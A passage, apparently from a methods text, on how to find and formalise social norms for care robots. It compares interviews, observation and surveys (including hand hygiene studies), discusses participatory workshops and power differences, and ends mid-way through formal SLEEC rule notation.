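The Munich team relied on people's own explanations of why they acted as they did. Sociologists have argued for decades about how far researchers can rely on such explanations. In 1957 Howard Becker and Blanche Geer argued that observation gives fuller information than interviews, because the researcher sees the event and what comes before and after it, and hears people explain it at the time. They wanted researchers to spell out every inference from an interview, check it by observation where possible, and otherwise claim only what the interview directly describes. Martin Trow replied the same year that different methods produce different kinds of data, which answer different questions.

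*Talk Is Cheap* (Jerolmack and Khan, 2014) revived the argument and coined the term "attitudinal fallacy" for the mistake of inferring what people do in a situation from what they say. Its best-known example is from the 1930s, when Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. In 251 visits to hotels, restaurants and campgrounds, only one business refused them. When he asked the same businesses six months later whether they would accept a Chinese guest, only one said yes.

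In a more recent example, Pager and Quillian surveyed employers about a hypothetical black applicant with a criminal record. The answers suggested that 61.7% of employers would call such a man back, but when men like this applied for jobs, 14.7% did. LaPiere's proprietors behaved better than they said they would and these employers behaved worse, so a researcher can't correct for the gap by discounting everything people say by a fixed amount. The second example also casts doubt on predictions made from vignettes. A story about an invented Mrs Holm may show what residents think an aide should do, but it is a poor basis for predicting what aides will do.

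Jerolmack and Khan accept that interviews can help to reconstruct past events, can reach practices that a researcher cannot watch, and can show what people expect and consider moral. They also mention that attitudes predict voting very well. They object to researchers who treat answers as a record of conduct without checking them.

Replies soon followed. The subtitle of *The "Attitudinal Fallacy" Is a Fallacy* (2014) calls for "many methods", and Cerulo (2014), in *Reassessing the Problem*, suggested three ways to moderate the critique. Tavory (2020), in *Interviews and Inference*, summarizes another objection, that talk is itself a kind of action and so matters in its own right.

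Both sides are partly right about norms, because a norm in Malle and colleagues' sense requires that people both demand a behavior and comply with the demand. People make the demand largely by talking. A nurse who tells a student "we don't walk in on that" is enforcing the norm, and if she tells an interviewer the same thing, she is at least reporting what she would enforce. Jerolmack and Khan's objection applies to compliance, since her statement is weak evidence that people stay out.

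Two older cases that they cite fit this reading. In one, factory workers exaggerated how often they went to union meetings. Dean, who studied them, concluded that they had unconsciously answered a different question, such as how often it would be appropriate to go. Their answers were wrong about attendance but probably right about the norm. In the other, people in a small Kansas town publicly held that drinking was wrong and voted to keep the town dry, although many of them drank moderately at home. Warriner, who studied the town, thought that the public disapproval and the private drinking were each appropriate in their own setting, and he didn't consider the residents liars. A care home could be similar if everyone there agreed that residents choose their own bedtime, but the evening shift had them all in bed by nine.

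### Hand hygiene as a test

Hand cleaning is unusually easy to measure, so researchers can use it to test how far what hospital staff say differs from what they do. The World Health Organization names five moments when staff should clean their hands: before touching a patient, before an aseptic task such as changing a dressing, after contact with body fluids, after touching a patient, and after touching the patient's surroundings. The Munich key set had no key for hand disinfection, so its log doesn't show how often people skipped this step, which the guide lists twice.

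Lamping, Tomsic and colleagues (*Do task and item difficulty affect overestimation of one's hand hygiene compliance?*, 2022) asked 93 physicians and 225 nurses in surgical clinics of six German hospitals to estimate how often they disinfected their hands at each of the five moments for hand hygiene. They compared the estimates with what infection control staff saw during ward rounds. Hilt, Berends and colleagues (*Compliance and Performance of Hand Hygiene in Dutch General Practice Offices*, 2025) compared the estimates of 36 people in four general practices with counts from electronic dispensers.

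Two other teams compared observers with devices. In *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026) used dispensers that log each use over Wi-Fi in a German intensive care unit. In *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues (2022) added infrared cameras in two rooms of an intensive care unit in São Paulo, so their system could also detect when somebody touched a patient and should have cleaned their hands.

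| Study | Who and when | What staff say | With an observer present | Device, no observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamping and colleagues | Physicians, before an aseptic task | 93% | 32% | – |
| Lamping and colleagues | Nurses, before an aseptic task | 93% | 56% | – |
| Rahe and colleagues | Intensive care staff, mornings | – | 70% | about 53% (estimate) |
| Casaroto and colleagues | Intensive care staff | – | 65% | 40% |
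| Hilt and colleagues | General practice staff | 86% | – | 41% |

Each team compared two of the three measures, and the teams worked in different places, so figures in one row shouldn't be subtracted from figures in another. But the differences all run in the same direction. People claim more than observers see, and they do less when no observer is there.

The German surgical figures are the most worrying for a robot that will help with dressings. Physicians overestimated their own compliance by 62 percentage points for aseptic tasks but by only 12 for the moment after touching a patient, and nurses showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The gap was widest where observers saw the lowest compliance. Physicians and nurses also gave almost identical estimates for aseptic tasks, although the observers found nurses far more careful, so a survey alone would have missed a real difference between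 two groups on the same ward. Only about 30% of those invited answered the questionnaire, and the observers recorded whoever was on the ward round, so the two samples only partly overlap.

Observation was subject to the Hawthorne effect, the change in people's behaviour when they know they are being watched. Rahe and colleagues measured it by having a trained student observe openly on ten mornings while the dispensers logged every use. In the observed rooms, staff disinfected their hands 3.9 times per patient per hour, compared with 2.6 times in the same rooms on other mornings. The extra disinfecting stopped as soon as the student left. The researchers therefore reduced the observed 70% by 24%, to an estimated 53%. This estimate is rough, because the drop from 3.9 to 2.6 is a third, which would give about 47%.

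The results also depended on who was observing. In the same unit, a well-known hygiene specialist had measured between 80% and 85% over the years, while the student measured 70%. A ward team can expect a similar difference if the head nurse observes one week and a doctoral student the next.

In São Paulo, the observers were off-duty physicians who told colleagues, if asked, that they were looking for problems on the unit. As far as they knew, nobody found out what they were counting. Compliance was still much higher when they were there. During those periods the system registered 70.6% and the physicians 64.7%, so the drop to 40.3% when they were absent can't simply be a fault of the device. But the system had technical trouble for almost half of its validation phase, and the second phase ran during the pandemic.

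*Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* puts the effect at 7 to 16 percentage points in studies from before 2009 and 30 to 34 points in later ones. In *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, an expert task force suggests ways of limiting or measuring it, including keeping observation periods short, giving staff time to get used to the observer, and comparing open with covert observation. A team studying norms could use the first two, but covert observation in a resident's room would be very hard to reconcile with consent.

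Self-reports sometimes agree with observation. Larson, Aiello and Cimiotti (2004), in *Assessing Nurses' Hand Hygiene Practices by Direct Observation or Self-Report*, had 119 nursing staff in two neonatal intensive care units fill in a diary card for one shift a month, and also observed the units for 206 hours. The number of times per hour that staff cleaned their hands did not differ significantly between the two methods. Recording a single shift probably made the self-reports more accurate than estimating a habit would have. Staff may also have cleaned their hands more often while being watched, in which case both figures could be too high even though they agree.

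Self-reports can also understate a behaviour. *A systematic review of observational methods used to quantify personal protective behaviours* reports that people claimed about twice as much hand hygiene as observers saw, but that in one Bangkok hospital 95.8% of health care workers said they wore a face covering and observers saw all of them wearing one. A mask is on or off for a whole shift and colleagues can see it, whereas hand disinfection, like knocking on a door, takes seconds and is easy to forget.

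Device counts can also be wrong. The Dutch dispensers counted only alcohol rub, and 17 of the 36 participants preferred soap and water. The researchers had asked them to use the rub, but if some kept washing at the sink, the true figure is higher than 41%. A dispenser also can't detect whether somebody used it at the right moment.

Jerolmack and Khan are right that what staff say about their own conduct is a poor measure of it. But open observation also overstates good conduct, by around 20 percentage points in the two intensive care units, so it can't serve as the final check that Becker and Geer had in mind. Both are better evidence of what people think they ought to do than of what they do. Rahe and colleagues point out that staff knew exactly how to improve and did so as soon as somebody was watching.

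Becker's Hospital Review's *Even while recording failures healthcare workers say they are hand hygiene compliant* describes a method that separates what staff think they should do about hand hygiene from what they do. Staff carried handheld devices for three two-hour periods, recording first what they thought they should do and afterwards what they did. Even while recording their own lapses, they kept reporting much higher compliance than they achieved. A ward team could adapt this for knocking or for interrupting a colleague, with paper cards instead of devices.

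### Three methods and the same nursing problems

*Operational Failures and Interruptions in Hospital Nursing* (Tucker and Spear, 2006) used observation, interviews and surveys to study how often American hospitals fail to supply nurses with the information, materials and equipment they need, for example when a medication is missing or a pump doesn't work. Tucker followed 11 nurses in six hospitals through complete shifts and recorded what they did minute by minute. She later interviewed six of them using a list of 31 questions. The team also surveyed 520 nurses from 48 units about their last shift, and asked the units' managers how many problems their nurses had.

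| Failures per eight-hour shift | Nurses' survey | Managers' survey | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Supplies, including meals | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Equipment | 0.98 | 0.80 | 1.1 |
| Medical orders | 0.54 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Staffing | 0.59 | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| These five together | 4.5 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Other | not asked | not asked | 2.0 |

The survey results closely match the observer's findings on medication, supplies and equipment. The interviews also support the finding on medication. One nurse described making seven phone calls before she could give urgent heart drugs to a patient who had just come from intensive care.

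On orders and staffing, the observer counted at least twice as many failures as the nurses reported. Tucker and Spear call the frequencies similar, which is fair for the first three categories but not for these two. One possible reason is that "staffing" includes nurses doing the work of aides or housekeepers. A nurse who does this every day may no longer regard it as a failure, while an observer working from a definition counts it each time. The samples also differ. The researchers chose hospitals with a reputation for excellent nursing for the observations, unit managers picked the nurses, and only 26% of those who received the survey returned it.

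Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the two methods cover different categories. The observer's total is 8.4 failures per shift, compared with 4.5 in the nurses' survey, but the survey left out the "other" category. For the five categories that both cover, the figures are 6.4 and 4.5, so the gap is about half as large.

The most useful result for a team looking for norms came from one incident, in which Tucker saw a doctor interrupt a nurse to tell her that he had just written an order for an antibiotic. Tucker took this as good communication because it made sure that the nurse didn't miss the order. In an interview, a nurse said that such interruptions were frustrating and demeaning when she was caring for a patient, because she knew to look in the order book and would do so when she had finished. Tucker had recorded the event correctly but misjudged what it meant to the person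 interrupted, and the researchers used the interview to change how they read their observation notes.

This was one nurse's view, and others may like to hear about an order in person. But a robot that drives up to a nurse to say that the dressings have arrived would be doing the same thing as the doctor. Tucker also saw a nurse get three messages within nine minutes that a patient needed pain medication, while she was preparing and giving some to another patient. The first message was useful, but a robot that can't tell whether somebody has already passed on a message would add a fourth.

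### What to do when the methods disagree

None of these studies compared interviews, observation and surveys as ways of finding norms for a robot. Stabenow and colleagues combined observation and interviews for a planned robot but didn't test one against the other. The hand hygiene studies tested measures of conduct under a rule that everyone already knew, and Tucker and Spear compared counts of failures. A proper comparison would have separate researchers use each method on the same ward for the same list of situations, and then check which of the resulting norms staff recognise and which the robot can follow without complaints. Without such a comparison, a team has to borrow from these neighbouring fields, and could work through a disagreement in this order:

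1. Check that the two results concern the same thing. Interviewees may have been talking about the day shift while the observer came in the evening, or one method may cover a category that the other leaves out, as with Tucker and Spear's totals.
2. Check that there are enough cases. If staff really knock at nine doors out of ten, an observer who watches ten doors has about a 26% chance of seeing two or more entries without a knock. Eight knocks out of ten therefore doesn't contradict an interviewee who says "nearly always".
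3. Look for faults in the method. A leading question, a counter that misses the sink, or an observer with authority can each produce a gap, and so can a note that gives an event the wrong meaning.
4. If the gap remains, find out whether people still demand the conduct, by looking for corrections and apologies in the field notes and by asking staff in private.
5. Ask the people who depart from the rule why they do so, without saying who reported it.

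If people demand the conduct and admit that they often fall short, the rule is professed but not followed. The team should record high force and low prevalence, and shouldn't average them into a rule of medium strength. If nobody would mind a breach, the rule probably exists only in the manual. The answers to the fifth question may also show that people are following a different norm the team hasn't found yet.

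Suppose that in the invented care home, 18 of 20 aides say that they always knock, and an observer on the day shift sees them knock at 37 of 40 doors. Several residents, however, say that staff come in without knocking. The residents turn out to be talking about the night, although the aides may also knock more when they are being observed. The night aides tell the interviewer that knocking wakes people up, and that a temp who knocked at every door was told off in the morning. The aides who said they always knock had been thinking of the day. The home has one norm for the day and nearly the opposite one for the night, so a robot that followed the day norm at night would wake residents.

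When people really do profess a rule without following it, the developers have to choose whether the robot should follow it. For hand hygiene the choice is easy. A robot that hands over sterile material should disinfect its gripper every time, whatever the staff do, because a lapse can infect a patient. The choice is harder if the manual requires a signature for every delivery and nobody has signed for years. A robot that waits for a signature will block the doorway until somebody moves it, but skipping the signature breaks a rule that the management may still want to keep. More interviews or observation won't settle that, because the staff and the managers have to decide which of them will give way.

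## Holding a workshop to decide what the robot should do

To settle a dispute like the one over signatures, a team can hold a workshop with the staff and the manager, and with the residents and relatives, whom the decision will also affect. The participants go through the norms from the fieldwork and decide whether the robot should follow each one, follow a changed version, or ignore it. They can also agree on a norm where none exists, such as which lane a robot should use in a hospital basement.

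People in a workshop can decide what the robot should do, whereas the other methods only collect what people already do and demand. Even in a group interview, nobody has to reach a decision. What people decide in a workshop isn't yet a norm in Malle and colleagues' sense, since nobody has followed it. It can become one once the robot arrives and people hold the robot, and each other, to what they agreed.

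### Choosing the participants

Apart from the manager, each group should have at least two people in the room, so that nobody has to speak for a group alone. In the invented care home, this could mean two day aides, two night aides, two nurses, two cleaners, three residents, two relatives and the manager. Somebody who knows the robot well should be there to answer questions, but shouldn't take part in the decisions.

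How a team recruits these people affects what it hears. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* (2024) describes three workshops in an Austrian care home, each with one care worker and one resident. The care organisation recruited the residents, and station leads chose them using their own assessment and scores from a test of memory and thinking. Excluding people with moderate or severe dementia was reasonable because the workshops depended on conversation. But the station leads were also choosing which residents would comment on their staff's work.

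Drawing lots is a fairer way to choose who takes part. Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025), in *Who Owns the Robot?*, suggest borrowing from citizens' assemblies, which select a representative sample of the population by lottery. A care home could draw names within each role from everyone who is willing and able to take part. For residents who can't take part, the team can bring field notes of how they react when somebody enters their room. These notes should count as evidence of what those residents want, even if aides at the workshop remember those reactions differently.

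Participants also need paid time. In *Towards Considerate Embodied AI*, the 2026 co-design study by researchers at Cornell Tech in New York, volunteers gave up to 42 hours over 14 weeks without pay. The researchers think this may have attracted people who were already enthusiastic about robots. Only five health care workers from the three sites could take part consistently.

### Correcting ideas about what robots can do

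People need an accurate idea of the robot to decide sensibly how it should behave. A participant in one of the Cambridge workshops that Axelsson and colleagues ran blamed *Transformers*, *Big Hero 6* and *Wall-E* for unrealistic expectations of what robots can feel and provide. In the Cornell Tech workshops, one person imagined a robot as a "flying angel" and another wanted one that ran on a ceiling track. An architect who lived at the rehabilitation facility pointed out that a flying robot would be unbearably noisy.

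The Cornell Tech researchers showed participants a real mobile robot in the first week and returned to robotics in several later sessions. Participants asked good questions about it. One wanted to know whether the robot's map would update quickly enough if he moved some stools, and the head of the sleep clinic asked what would happen on a wet shower floor. But participants found a demonstration of the control system "too technical", even though the researchers had simplified it, and got more out of a session on the history of robots.

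Bai, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Considerate Human-Robot Coexistence*, interviewed nine of the participants after the workshops. Five now found healthcare robots more promising than before, three had not changed their minds, and one found them slightly less promising because she had come in "imagining robots doing everything". These ratings were made from memory and measure enthusiasm. Before a workshop on norms, it is more important to check whether people's beliefs about the robot are correct. If half the room thinks the robot can tell whether a resident is asleep, the group may well agree on a rule it can't follow.

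The simplest remedy is to demonstrate the actual robot in the actual corridor, including what happens when somebody leaves a box in its way. A few factual questions afterwards will show whether the demonstration worked. In a study meant to invent new robots, such a demonstration can narrow people's imagination, a criticism the Cornell Tech researchers discuss. It does less harm when the home has already chosen its robot and only has to decide how the robot should behave.

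### Working through cases from the fieldwork

Everyone will say yes to a general question such as "Should the robot respect privacy?", so the workshop should discuss particular cases. The Austrian researchers followed seven care workers for four to eight hours each and used what they saw to adapt their discussion cards to the participants' circumstances. At Cornell Tech, participants moved small objects around 3D-printed models of care rooms, which made problems of space and workflow easier to talk about. A team can borrow both ideas, but it should alter the details of real incidents so that nobody recognises a colleague who made a mistake.

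Suppose the robot in the invented care home is to refill water jugs during the night. The night aides enter residents' rooms without knocking, and an engineer who had only the list of norms would have the robot do the same. The residents might say that they accept a quiet aide they know but don't want a machine beside the bed while they sleep.

The fieldwork should supply most of the cases, but each group needs the chance to add its own. Whoever writes the list of cases also decides what the workshop won't discuss, and a manager who approves the list beforehand might remove the most awkward case.

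### Separate groups first, then everyone together

Participants should write down their own answer to each case before anyone speaks. In Cambridge, participants filled in individual worksheets on ethical issues, and these became the main data, so even someone who said nothing in the discussion could contribute to the results.

The aides, the nurses and the residents should then discuss the cases in separate groups, without the manager, so that people talk only with others of the same rank. Each group chooses someone to present its proposal when everyone meets. This way, the manager can hear that "the night aides think the signature is pointless" without learning who said it first.

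The Cornell Tech researchers make a good case for mixing the groups instead. They criticise earlier projects that consulted each group separately and left researchers to combine the results. They put health care workers, patients, artists and programmers into mixed teams for the whole 14 weeks, and eight of the 11 people they interviewed individually stressed how much they had learned from one another. One programmer, for instance, said he had never known what a doctor's day was like.

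This probably works well when the task is to invent something and nobody in the team can punish anybody else. A physician can't change a programmer's shifts the way a care home manager can change an aide's. If the groups meet afterwards, the participants also combine the results themselves, which answers most of the criticism. Mixed discussion has the clear advantage that workers hear from the people receiving care. The Austrian researchers paired workers with residents because the workers kept saying that good care depends on the person receiving it. But a resident may find it hard to contradict the worker who will help her wash the next day, unless she already knows that other residents agree with her.

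### Recording dissent and returning the result

When everyone meets, the facilitator shouldn't settle a case by a show of hands. Only three of the 14 participants in the invented home are residents, so a united staff would outvote them every time, even about the residents' own bedrooms. It is better to ask who would bear the consequences of each proposal and to look for one that those people can accept. If there isn't one, the record should say so.

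| Entry in the record | Night water jugs |
|---|---|
| Existing norm | Aides go in at night without knocking |
| Aides' proposal | The robot does the same |
| Residents' proposal | No robot in the room while somebody is asleep |
| Decision | The robot fills the jugs before bedtime; at night it stops at the door and an aide carries the jug in |
| Dissent | Both night aides: this saves them hardly any walking. One resident: she would like the robot to come in at night |
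| Next review | Three months after the robot arrives |

The dissent is useful to the developers. The resident who wants the robot to come in shows that the rule could allow individual exceptions, which a robot may remember more reliably than a temp. The night aides' objection is a sign that they may soon start sending the robot in anyway. At Cornell Tech, members of the sleep clinic team disagreed about how a drawer should open and how its door should work during night-time tasks. The researchers list this as a limitation of their study, under group dynamics. In a study of norms it would be a finding, because the dispute may well have been about what staff may do near a sleeping patient.

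Finally, the team returns the written result to the participants. The Cornell Tech participants reviewed and confirmed the summaries of their work, and a ward team should do the same for each decision and each dissent. People should receive the result individually and have a few days to answer, since someone who kept quiet in the room may object in private. Colleagues who weren't there should see it too. The confirmed result can then enter the process that *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) proposes for turning norms into requirements that engineers can verify.

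### Fourteen weeks at Cornell Tech

The 22 participants in the Cornell Tech study met for three hours a week to design robots for an emergency department, a sleep disorder clinic and a long-term rehabilitation facility. They included nine programmers, eight health care workers, six makers, five artists and two residents of the rehabilitation facility, and many had more than one role. None of the health care workers gave nursing as their expertise, although one didn't specify any. The health care workers from the three sites were three physicians, a medical student and an art therapist.

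The teams began with a panel of health care workers and the model rooms, then drew storyboards of 19 robot roles, built seven cardboard prototypes and finally made three full-size robots. The emergency department's robot dispensed medical kits, the sleep clinic's greeted patients and carried supplies, and the rehabilitation facility's played music and showed the day's schedule. Building larger versions exposed practical mistakes. The sleep clinic team, for example, swapped two drawers so that technicians wouldn't have to stoop.

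The researchers also derived eight guidelines for people who run design workshops, such as starting from people's needs instead of the available technology. None of the main results is a list of norms, which is reasonable, since the study set out to design robots. A few norms still come up in the discussions. When one participant suggested that a robot should stop if its sensor detects someone coming, "so the person can go by", she was probably applying a norm that people already follow in corridors. Another described her "instant dislike" of a robot that had forced her off a narrow pavement, which suggests it had broken a norm. A facilitator looking for norms would have asked who else would object, and whether a robot carrying emergency supplies may go first.

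### Three workshops in Cambridge

The 2025 Cambridge study was about robots that coach people in wellbeing, for instance by leading them through a positive psychology exercise. It also had 22 participants, in three groups. Six were visitors to a science festival, 12 were attending a conference for women in computer science, and four were academics interested in the history and philosophy of science.

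The festival visitors each did an exercise with one of two robots, 90 and 36 centimetres tall. They then filled in the worksheet, called the Social Robot Co-Design Canvas on Ethics, and spoke with a researcher for about ten minutes. They had no group discussion, so by the definition used here these were short interviews. The other two groups watched a video of a person with the larger robot, filled in the worksheet, and talked for about 40 minutes.

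The canvas has six topics: physical safety, data security, transparency, equality across users, emotional consideration and behaviour enforcement. Two of the researchers took notes during the discussions and then grouped the answers into themes. They did not record anyone, because they wanted people to speak freely. They present the result as four questions developers should ask about a robot: whether it is safe and how anyone can know that, who it is built for and with, who owns it and its data, and why it should be a robot at all.

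The output contains even fewer norms than the eight guidelines, because a question doesn't specify what a robot should do. Some of the individual answers are closer to norms. The table sorts examples from both projects, counting something as a design wish if people would like it but wouldn't blame anyone if it were missing.

| Suggestion | Who made it | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| The robot should look like a bear, so that it isn't "just furniture" | Emergency team, *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* | Design wish |
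| Technicians should reach the drawer without stooping | Sleep clinic team, *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* | Design wish |
| The robot should stop to let a person pass | One participant, *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* | Existing norm, probably, applied to a robot |
| Staff should ask patients whether they are comfortable with robots, and leave out those who say no | One interviewee, Bai and colleagues | Proposed norm for staff |
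| The robot's memory should be deleted after each session | One festival visitor, Axelsson and colleagues | Proposed norm for whoever runs the robot |
| The robot should answer questions about its intentions and abilities | One festival visitor, Axelsson and colleagues | Design wish that could become a norm |
| Safety requirements should be part of the robot's design | One conference participant, Axelsson and colleagues | Too general to be either |

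Two of the proposed norms apply to people, although the participants were discussing robots. Workshops will often produce such norms, and the team should keep them, because the robot can't ask patients for consent before it enters the room. Each suggestion comes from one person or one team, and neither project asked the whole group to accept or reject it, which would have turned the suggestion into a decision.

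### Choosing the rules by survey instead

Letting people choose a robot's rules by questionnaire would be cheaper, and some researchers have proposed this for care robots. They tested the idea on an invented patient, Annie, who refuses to take her medicine. Respondents saw 12 actions a robot might take in response. Six intruded on her privacy to different degrees, such as recording her refusal or telling her doctor, and six limited her autonomy, from asking her again to physically restraining her. For each of eight illnesses that Annie might develop without the medicine, respondents marked the actions they considered permissible. The illnesses were all non-fatal and ranged in severity from 0.003 to 0.778, on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is equivalent to death.

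The researchers kept responses from 223 of the 304 people who completed the survey on Mechanical Turk, excluding those who had failed a control question, seemed to be outside the United States, or shared an internet address with another respondent. Respondents also ranked the actions by how invasive they were. Their agreement was 0.37 for privacy and 0.64 for autonomy, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). They accepted more intrusion for more serious illnesses. For about half of the 96 combinations of action and illness, more than 75% of respondents gave the same answer.

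The researchers derived five rules from these results. The robot should always ask again, never restrain a person, and always do something if the patient risks acute schizophrenia. If the illness is severe, the robot should record the refusal and inform the doctor or a trusted person. If it is less severe, the robot should never constrain the patient's autonomy.

These rules specify a robot's actions and the conditions for them, which makes them more usable than anything either series of workshops produced. But the researchers had wanted rules that nearly everyone accepts. On a yes-or-no question, the more common answer always gets at least 50%, so 75% agreement is only halfway from an even split to unanimity, and up to a quarter of the respondents may object. Few of the respondents worked in health care, and the survey could not show what Annie herself would want.

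Discussing the case in a workshop would also have changed the question. A nurse would ask why Annie is refusing. If the tablets make her dizzy, the robot should tell the nurse about the dizziness, which wasn't one of the 12 actions. A resident might ask how often a robot that will "always ask again" would do so, since repeating a request every ten minutes is nagging. The researchers acknowledge that respondents had to fill in missing details. They expect more agreement about a real robot in a particular place, which seems likely but still needs testing.

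In a survey, everybody's answer counts equally and the manager doesn't see who gave which answer, which is hard to achieve in a workshop. A team could therefore use the workshop to work out the options and a short anonymous survey of the whole home to check how many people accept them. In the invented home, the team would also learn whether the two night aides are the only ones who object to stopping at the door.

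Researchers have also used community discussion to find norms for AI systems without bodies. STELA, a 2024 study by Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, elicited norms for language models from community groups, and Axelsson and colleagues cite it as an approach for robotics to adopt. It is hard to say whose norms should apply to language models, because people everywhere use them. This is easier in a care home, where the organisers know who lives and works there and can invite them. But differences in power are harder to handle there, because the participants depend on one another every day.

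### Does the norm deserve to be followed?

Philosophers have objected to the idea of robots that follow norms because a norm can be common without being good. A norm may be biased. If a company asks its staff what a robot receptionist should do, and they agree that visitors should uncover their faces when they come in, the robot would offend Muslim women who veil their faces, even if nobody intended it. A norm may also be out of date. People in Europe gave up shaking hands within weeks when the COVID-19 pandemic began, but a robot that had learned to offer its hand would have kept offering it.

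People may only appear to share a norm. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that many college students disliked heavy drinking but went along with it because they thought they were almost alone in disliking it. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance. Such a norm still meets Malle and colleagues' definition, so observers and interviewers could describe it accurately and still give the robot a rule that hardly anyone wants.

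Workshops seem well suited to deciding what the robot should do, because participants can reject a norm as well as describe it. The philosophers recommend discussions in which people say whether they really endorse a norm. But pluralistic ignorance is most harmful in an open discussion. If the first three aides defend a norm, the fourth will probably think she is the only one who minds it.

A secret ballot before the workshop can reveal this. Suppose that aides in the invented home get every resident dressed before the morning drinks, and the team needs to know whether the robot should skip residents who are still in bed. The ballot asks all 16 aides whether they would be happy to drop the norm, and how many of their 15 colleagues they think would say yes. Twelve say yes, but on average the aides guess that four of their colleagues would. If the facilitator opens the discussion with these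 two numbers, no aide has to be the first to say they would drop the norm.

Bias is harder to deal with, because the people who could point it out may be absent from the workshop or at a disadvantage in it. All the care workers in the Austrian study had a history of immigration, and they gave their interviews in German, their second or third language. In a workshop held in German, a manager who grew up speaking it would find it easier than they would to make a weak argument sound reasonable. Written answers, an interpreter and time to prepare in separate groups would help, but probably wouldn't remove the disadvantage entirely.

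Managers also have power over staff more directly. The academics in the Cambridge study said they wouldn't use a wellbeing robot if their employer had access to the data. They worried that an employer might require them to use it and to "perform a type of wellness". They could say this freely because the robot was hypothetical and they were talking to researchers. The worker in Odense who asked Tornbjerg Eriksen not to tell the technical manager about the robots' faults would hardly have mentioned them in a workshop with him. Some participants pointed out that the canvas didn't ask about such things, and Axelsson and colleagues later rewrote their four questions to ask who has power over the robot and whose interests it serves.

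A home can't remove the manager's power, because the manager answers to the law and the owners for what the robot does. But before the workshop, it can ask the manager to agree to reply in writing to every decision and give reasons for each refusal. Staff will then at least know whether the signature rule was kept because a regulator requires it or because nobody wanted to change the form.

Staff have a similar power over residents, and it is easier to overlook because they usually use it for the residents' good. If a workshop discussed Stegner and Mutlu's guideline on candy, the caregivers' medical reasons would make a resident who just likes candy sound unreasonable. The facilitator should separate the question of whether candy is dangerous for this resident from the question of who may decide. A competent adult can usually refuse medical advice, and the robot shouldn't take that choice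 away from her just because most people at the workshop would.

Whether a workshop corrects bad norms or makes them look legitimate depends largely on who chose the participants, whether they could object in private, and what the manager does with the result. There is little evidence on this. Neither the Cornell Tech nor the Cambridge researchers compared what people said in the workshop with a secret vote, so nobody knows how much the participants held back.

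The robot can also change the norms. Nurses may have to keep reminding patients what they can't ask it for, and residents who get their drinks from a machine may start to think that calling an aide is a nuisance. Nobody can decide in advance whether to accept such norms, so the same people should meet again after the robot has been in use for a few months, with new field notes and the old record of who disagreed.

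## Writing the findings as rules a robot can follow

Participants in the workshop at the invented care home decided that at night the robot stops at the door and an aide carries the water jug in. Anyone who works there would know what that means, but a programmer would still have to ask when the night begins, how the robot lets the aide know that it has arrived, and what it does with the jug if nobody comes. A team has to answer questions like these for every norm it wants the robot to follow, and then check that the answers don't contradict one another.

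One well-developed method uses SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules, which state norms in a restricted kind of English that software can check. Townsend and colleagues proposed a way of drawing up such rules in 2022. Calinescu and colleagues have since built it into a five-stage process: list what the robot can do, write the rules, check them against each other, build them into the robot, and verify that its design obeys them.

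### Starting from what the robot can do

A rule can refer only to things the robot can sense or do, so the process starts with a list of these capabilities. Some are events, which happen at a particular instant, such as MealTime or CallEmergencySupport. Others are measures, which the robot can look up whenever it needs them, such as userOccupied. (By convention, events start with a capital letter and measures with a small one.)

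Calinescu and colleagues work through the example of ALMI, a mobile robot with an arm that helps somebody with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped define its two tasks: helping to cook a simple pasta dish, and calling emergency support if the user is lying on the floor or there is a fire.

The group then identifies the principles that matter for these tasks, such as privacy, avoiding harm and human autonomy. A robot can't detect a principle such as autonomy, so the group chooses a more concrete proxy for it and links the proxy to a capability. For ALMI, the proxy for autonomy is assent, and the capability is humanAssents, which uses voice recognition to tell whether the user agrees to a call.

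The principles come from laws, ethical guidelines and professional codes, and from customs and social conventions. A team that has interviewed and observed the staff already has many of these, so it can work through the stage partly in reverse and ask, for each norm, which events and measures the robot would need. Interviewees' answers to "What would have made it all right?" become exceptions, and the functions in a FRAM model become candidate actions. Going through the principles is still worthwhile, because staff may never mention a data protection law that using the robot's camera would break.

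Sometimes a rule needs a capability the robot doesn't have. The team can add the capability, drop the task, or give up on the robot. Calinescu and colleagues consider cancelling a project a valid outcome of the process. For example, if residents don't want a robot in the room while they sleep, and the robot can't tell whether they are asleep, the home may be better off keeping it out of bedrooms at night.

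### Reading a rule

A SLEEC rule has this form:

```
when TRIGGER and CONDITION then RESPONSE within TIME
unless EXCEPTION then OTHER RESPONSE
```

The trigger is an event. The condition, the time limit and the "unless" part, called a defeater, are optional, and a rule can have several defeaters. If a defeater has no response of its own, the rule simply doesn't apply when the exception holds. An "otherwise" part can add a fallback for when the deadline passes. The decision about the water jugs might become:

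```
when NightJugDue then HandOverAtDoor within 10 minutes
otherwise ReturnJug within 5 minutes
```

Whoever writes this has to choose the ten minutes, which nobody at the workshop mentioned.

The small words have exact meanings. A robot that must call "within 4 minutes" has to call once, at any moment in that time, whereas one that must "not call within 4 minutes" may not call at any moment in it. "Unless" is harder. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, point out that it commits a speaker to less than people tend to assume. "The aide knocks unless the resident is asleep" means that she knocks if he is awake. It suggests that she doesn't knock if he is asleep, but one could add "and if he is asleep, she knocks softly" without contradiction. The words "in which case" supply the missing half:

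A unless B in which case C = (¬B → A) ∧ (B → C)

Their main example is a nursing home rule from the 2022 method. A robot should open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. Let a mean that the user asks, d that the user is dressed, and h that the user is highly distressed. The robot's possible duties are o (open the curtains), n (don't open them) and s (say why not). The rule then has three parts:

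- a ∧ d → o
- a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s
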